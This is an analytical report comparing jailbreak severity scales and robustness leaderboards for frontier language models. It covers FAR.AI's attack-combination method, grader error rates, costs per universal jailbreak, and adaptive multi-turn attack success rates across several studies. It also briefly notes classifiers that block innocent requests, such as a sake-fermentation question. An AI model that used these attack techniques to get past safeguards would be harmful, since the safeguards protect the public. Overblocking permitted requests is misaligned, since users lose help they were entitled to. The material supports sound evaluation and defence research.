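Anthropic also responded by proposing, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, a common way to score jailbreaks. One aim was a standard definition of "universal jailbreak", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own version.

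| What the scale rates | CNAS, June | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks | Universality | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Length of task, from one answer to long agent work | Depth | No separate score | No separate score |
| Effort to turn it into an attack | No separate score | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
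| How easily others can get it | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

Anthropic's scale accounts for expert time mainly in its discoverability score, which is zero for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work and the maximum for one that is already public. Neither industry scale has a separate score for depth, the property that best distinguishes UK AISI's results on Fable 5 from its results on GPT-5.5.

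Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's draft, where a jailbreak that adds nothing to widely available tools scores zero overall, whatever its other three scores are. The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

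By that rule, and on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would also score zero. This means Anthropic proposed a scale that would have cleared its own model, which the government had restricted. The rule is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from a bypass that provides only what free tools already do. But the score depends on who measures the gain and how thoroughly they test the bypass, and CNAS would have the government do the measuring.

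In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By September it was using the new vocabulary, and reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The September standard is easier to meet, because a universal jailbreak that was hard to find and use might not count as critical.

The Frontier Model Forum's framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyber attack. This is a much lower standard than Anthropic's for a universal jailbreak, which must unblock most or all hacking tasks. The Forum planned to collect comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026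 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

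## Academic and non-profit leaderboards up to late 2026

Academic researchers were ranking models by their resistance to jailbreaks about two years before the industry drafted a common severity scale. Three benchmarks from 2024 served as templates for later ones. HarmBench combined a list of harmful requests with a set of automated attacks and a model that graded the answers. The British and American institutes took many of their test requests from it. JailbreakBench kept a public archive of successful attacks for anyone to rerun. StrongREJECT focused on grading, because many supposed jailbreaks had produced useless answers.

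### Why scores on fixed tests date quickly

Developers can train a model to refuse every request on a published list and to resist published attacks. For this reason, Timm and colleagues, who built FAR.AI's leaderboard, expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do worse than new versions of the same idea. A model's score on an old benchmark can therefore rise without the model getting better at resisting new attacks.

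Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, marked its *Adversarial Robustness* test as deprecated in January 2025. The test ranked models by how many of a fixed set of 1,000 human-written prompts drew a seriously harmful answer. The company's *Fortress* test uses more than 1,010 expert-written prompts, about half of them private. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, so a model that refuses everything scores well on risk but badly on over-refusal.

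Grading methods also go out of date. Some older tests counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer began by agreeing to help. OpenAI now trains its models to answer the harmless part of a dangerous request, so a request for help building explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. A grader that checked only the opening words would count that answer as a successful attack.

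### The Fudan report of January 2026

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai, measured how far safety scores fall when models are attacked. They scored five chat models on standard benchmarks and again under established jailbreak attacks, with higher scores meaning safer models.

| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under jailbreak attacks |
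|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

Every model did much worse under attack, and the ranking changed. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the benchmarks but second under attack. In their written summary, the researchers nevertheless rank it last or nearly last on every measure, which contradicts their own figures. They also give Grok the same score, 45.97%, for safety in 18 languages and for regulatory compliance, which looks like a copying error.

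The same team tested the models on requests that combined text with images. GPT-5.2 scored 97.2% under attack and 92.1% on the benchmarks. An attack can't make a model safer, so the two tests probably used requests of different difficulty. If the text tests did too, the lower scores under attack in the table reflect the change of requests as well as the attacks.

Cisco, which sells security products, studied 15 closed models from five American companies and got a different ranking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that its researchers compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about 18% to 73%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut that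 by more than 40 points, which again makes Grok look much safer than Gemini. Cisco found no public benchmark or model documentation that showed this effect of the reasoning setting.

Single-message attacks succeeded fairly often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but longer attacks succeeded about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of the 15 models. As with the Fudan image tests, this suggests the two parts of the study differed in more than the number of messages.

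### How FAR.AI built its test

FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It covers harmful requests for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Each domain has 72 requests, half of them technical questions with no stated purpose and half openly malicious. Outside specialists reviewed the technical questions and disagreed most about those on chemistry and explosives, which can have an innocent reading.

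The attacks combine known techniques, such as role-play, claims of authority, disguised text and scripted follow-up messages. More than 100 million combinations are possible. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, spreading them evenly across the basic techniques and tailoring none to a particular model.

Running 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered them in three stages. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests, and FAR.AI called an attack universal for a domain if it worked on at least 75% of them.

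For every answer, three automated graders checked whether the model had complied, whether the answer addressed the request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. An attack succeeded only if the answer passed all three checks. Five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to test the graders. The graders agreed with the people on 89% of the answers, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These figures slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, because FAR.AI rechecked only the cases where people and graders disagreed. Before the recheck, the graders had missed 28.5% of the successful attacks.

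The missed successes make the 75% threshold much stricter than it sounds. If an attack truly works on a share *t* of the requests, the graders will on average report

measured rate = 0.764 × *t* + 0.023 × (1 − *t*).

*t* has to be about 98% for the measured rate to reach 75%, so the counts below probably leave out many attacks that a criminal would find reliable enough. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the true number may be higher.

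### Two models that broke and two that held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-built attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

An attack counts as successful here if it was universal in at least one domain. Against Grok, 6.3% of random combinations succeeded, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. Against Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Random and expert attacks succeeded most in the same domains, so the red-teamer mainly exploited weaknesses that random attacks had already exposed.

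*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* combines the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. These totals overstate the number of separate weaknesses because many of the attacks share techniques, and a developer who blocked one technique might stop dozens of attacks.

The finding of zero successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is solid for the attacks FAR.AI used. If either model had been as weak as Gemini, the chance of 1,000 independent random attacks all failing would have been less than one in ten million. FAR.AI also ran the first stage on these two models at a medium reasoning setting, which usually makes a model easier to break. The graders tended to miss successes, but they are unlikely to have missed many here, because human reviewers confirmed no jailbreaks in 200 answers from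 the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Part of this resistance comes from blocking requests before they reach the model. When FAR.AI sent its requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one at that stage. OpenAI's system blocked at least 80% of those about biology and hacking but no more than 20% in any other domain, so GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance on chemistry and explosives depended more on its own refusals and on later checks.

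Broad blocking also stops innocent users, and the leaderboard doesn't measure how many. Gleave said he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a biology question and handed it to a weaker model. Counting such cases might narrow the gap between the companies, but it could hardly close a gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weaker evidence than the other results of zero, because the graders missed a third of the successful biology attacks. Even a perfect jailbreak would have scored about 67% on average and usually fallen short of the threshold. But both companies clearly protect biology more than other subjects, the same kind of gap that UK AISI found in 2025. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and none of those about explosives, and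 xAI's blocked more than 80% of the biology requests.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing what it spent searching each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. For hacking alone, the average for Grok was $24.

FAR.AI said in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and none worked reliably in biology.

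A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled the cost for somebody who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 (103 in the calculation). In outline,

cost = price per request × requests per candidate × (candidates ÷ expected successes) × duplication factor.

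The duplication factor raises the estimated cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because an attacker searching at random is then less likely to find a different one. On this model, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These figures are higher than the averages and probably more realistic, but almost anyone could still afford the attack.

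For a model with no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with about 3, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number of successes when none are found. This gives their minimum of $14,200.

The $14,200 figure is less reliable than the method behind it. FAR.AI reports it for every combination of model and domain without a success, including biology on Grok and Gemini, although the price per request presumably differs between models. The figure is also the same whether an attacker screens candidates first or skips the screening and tests every candidate on 103 requests. If almost no candidates pass the screening, an attacker who uses it sends about a thirteenth as many requests, so the formula should give a minimum closer to $1,100. FAR.AI doesn't explain the difference, and it may have applied one ceiling to all the blank results.

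This affects FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking models varies more than a hundredfold. That claim also compares an average of actual spending ($58) with a modelled minimum ($14,200). When both figures are modelled, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok's median domain and 36-fold for Gemini's, and far smaller if the right minimum is about $1,100 instead of $14,200. The counts in the table are better evidence than the dollar figures and rank the models in the same order.

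Timm and colleagues warn that the costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so the figures measure relative difficulty, not market prices. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Some researchers have found that jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, by up to 92% on one measure, but Anthropic more recently found that the loss almost disappears in the newest models. Tom's Hardware reports that the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale treats what an attacker gains as the most important part of a jailbreak's severity. FAR.AI plans to add tests of this in later versions.

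### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the known or easily discovered jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection can reliably get the model to help with the five kinds of harm. FAR.AI chose attacks that other leading developers already resist with publicly described defences. Its recommendations include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

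A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but failing it is more informative, because the developer can't excuse the failure by claiming that the problem is unsolved. Gleave described one company that treated a serious universal jailbreak as a top priority and another that replied that fixing the same kind of flaw was not on its roadmap. These responses support UK AISI's view that developers' effort explains most of the differences between models.

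The standard will probably go out of date as the 2024 benchmarks did, and FAR.AI intends to revise it as attacks change.

### New versions against old ones

FAR.AI also tested the previous models from three of the companies. Grok 4.5 did not improve on Grok 4.3 overall. Expert-built attacks yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

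xAI may have improved since then. F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, scored Grok 4.5 at 45.2 on its own index in August, down from 70.3 for Grok 4.3, with higher scores being safer. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives 93.3 to the later Grok 4.7. An improvement that large within months fits FAR.AI's claim that the weaknesses are fixable, though it would also appear if xAI had trained its model on the sort of attacks F5 uses.

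FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or in the newer Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was therefore too easy to show whether the new versions were stronger. Measuring any difference would require harder attacks.

### The HackAgent study

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's models with HackAgent, a program in which one AI model attacks another. HackAgent sent the models 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from hate speech to malware, without guidance from a human expert. Five judge models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed.

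| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that branches and adapts to the answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (incomplete) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Branching search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

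The fixed disguises almost never worked, despite about 47,000 attempts against each of the two models. An attacker that could read the refusals and try again did far better. When the cheap adaptive attacks succeeded, they usually did so within one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. Franco concludes that these models remain "reliably breakable", which is true for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer. An attacker who wanted an answer to one particular request would usually fail, especially against Fable 5.

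Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8, but FAR.AI's test was too easy to reveal this improvement. Much of the gain came from Fable 5 often giving no answer. In the branching search, it responded to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models answered, the search succeeded about equally often against both (9.7% and 10.1%).

The newest model, Fable 5.1, appears to resist attacks less well than Fable 5, but Franco tested it months later with a stronger attacking model. That may explain part of the rise in successful attacks, particularly for the single persuasive message, where success depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes. Rerunning Fable 5 with the new attacker would show how much. The three models also had different weak points. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests such as exploit development, and Fable 5.1 with requests involving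 psychological manipulation, where persuasion succeeded 45.6% of the time.

The choice of judges also changed the results. The 15 June version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used a majority vote of three judges and reported that the strongest attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11% to 12% of requests. One of those judges had approved 99% to 100% of the items it reviewed. A stricter panel lowered the highest rate for the same model to 8.52%.

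The date of that first version suggests that Franco attacked Fable 5 in the three days before its withdrawal, which may be why one of the four campaigns on the model is incomplete. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, after Anthropic had restored it with the new classifier, so the two groups attacked slightly different safeguards.

Franco's 2.72% and FAR.AI's zero can both be right because Franco counted each harmful answer on any of 55 subjects, while FAR.AI required a single method to work on nearly all the requests about a kind of weapon or about hacking.

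### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held here and not against UK AISI

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In the same month, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Both results are believable because the two groups ran very different tests.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, such as UK AISI's automated attack from February. Timm and colleagues expect these attacks to work best against the models on which fixed attacks stop working, but the search is too expensive to repeat for thousands of attacks. UK AISI's testers changed their approach after every failure. Even without inside information, adaptive search succeeded 5% of the time against Fable 5 in Franco's tests, compared with 0.04% for fixed disguises.

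UK AISI also had inside information about the safeguards, while FAR.AI had the same access as an ordinary customer. When an attack failed, FAR.AI learned little about which layer had stopped it, but its method did not use that information anyway.

The timing of FAR.AI's test favoured GPT-5.6. The test ran in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to fix the problems UK AISI had found before the release.

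The tasks also differed. FAR.AI asked for single written answers, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, while some of UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks. A complete set of instructions for an attack may be easier for a classifier to recognise than one suspicious step among many ordinary ones. FAR.AI could have missed a weakness that appears only when the model works as an agent.

Of these differences, adaptation and access probably matter most. Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, whereas UK AISI often needed hours. His figure comes from an interview, not a timed test. If it is roughly right, inside information and long practice on the same company's systems explain most of the gap.

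Which result matters more depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's test fairly imitates an attacker who collects techniques from forums and code repositories. That person would now fail against GPT-5.6 Sol but would break Grok 4.5 in an afternoon. A well-funded group could hire people who adapt their attacks, or buy a finished jailbreak from them. Gleave compared working jailbreaks for the strongest models to unpublished software flaws, which their owners keep secret because they lose their value once the developer knows. FAR.AI's scores of zero are consistent with Davies's account that his team had broken every frontier system it tested.

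### Leaderboards since July

FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. It says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. *Security Stress Test* (2026), its May report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. That failure was due more to neglect than to open weights, since DeepSeek could at least have trained the new model against a known attack.

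Two companies published new rankings on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, which FAR.AI's ranking leaves out. Because it relies largely on public tests and common techniques, it will become outdated as the earlier benchmarks did.

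Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes separate tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models and keeps the test items private. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, which is 5.7% in chemistry and 6.2% in biology for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% in chemistry for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would have about a 59% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards and about a 19% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. Attempts on the same request are rarely independent, so the true figures are probably lower, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

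Gray Swan sells private evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. The results show no sign of favouritism towards Nvidia, because one of its models was the most vulnerable to hijacking through hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%.
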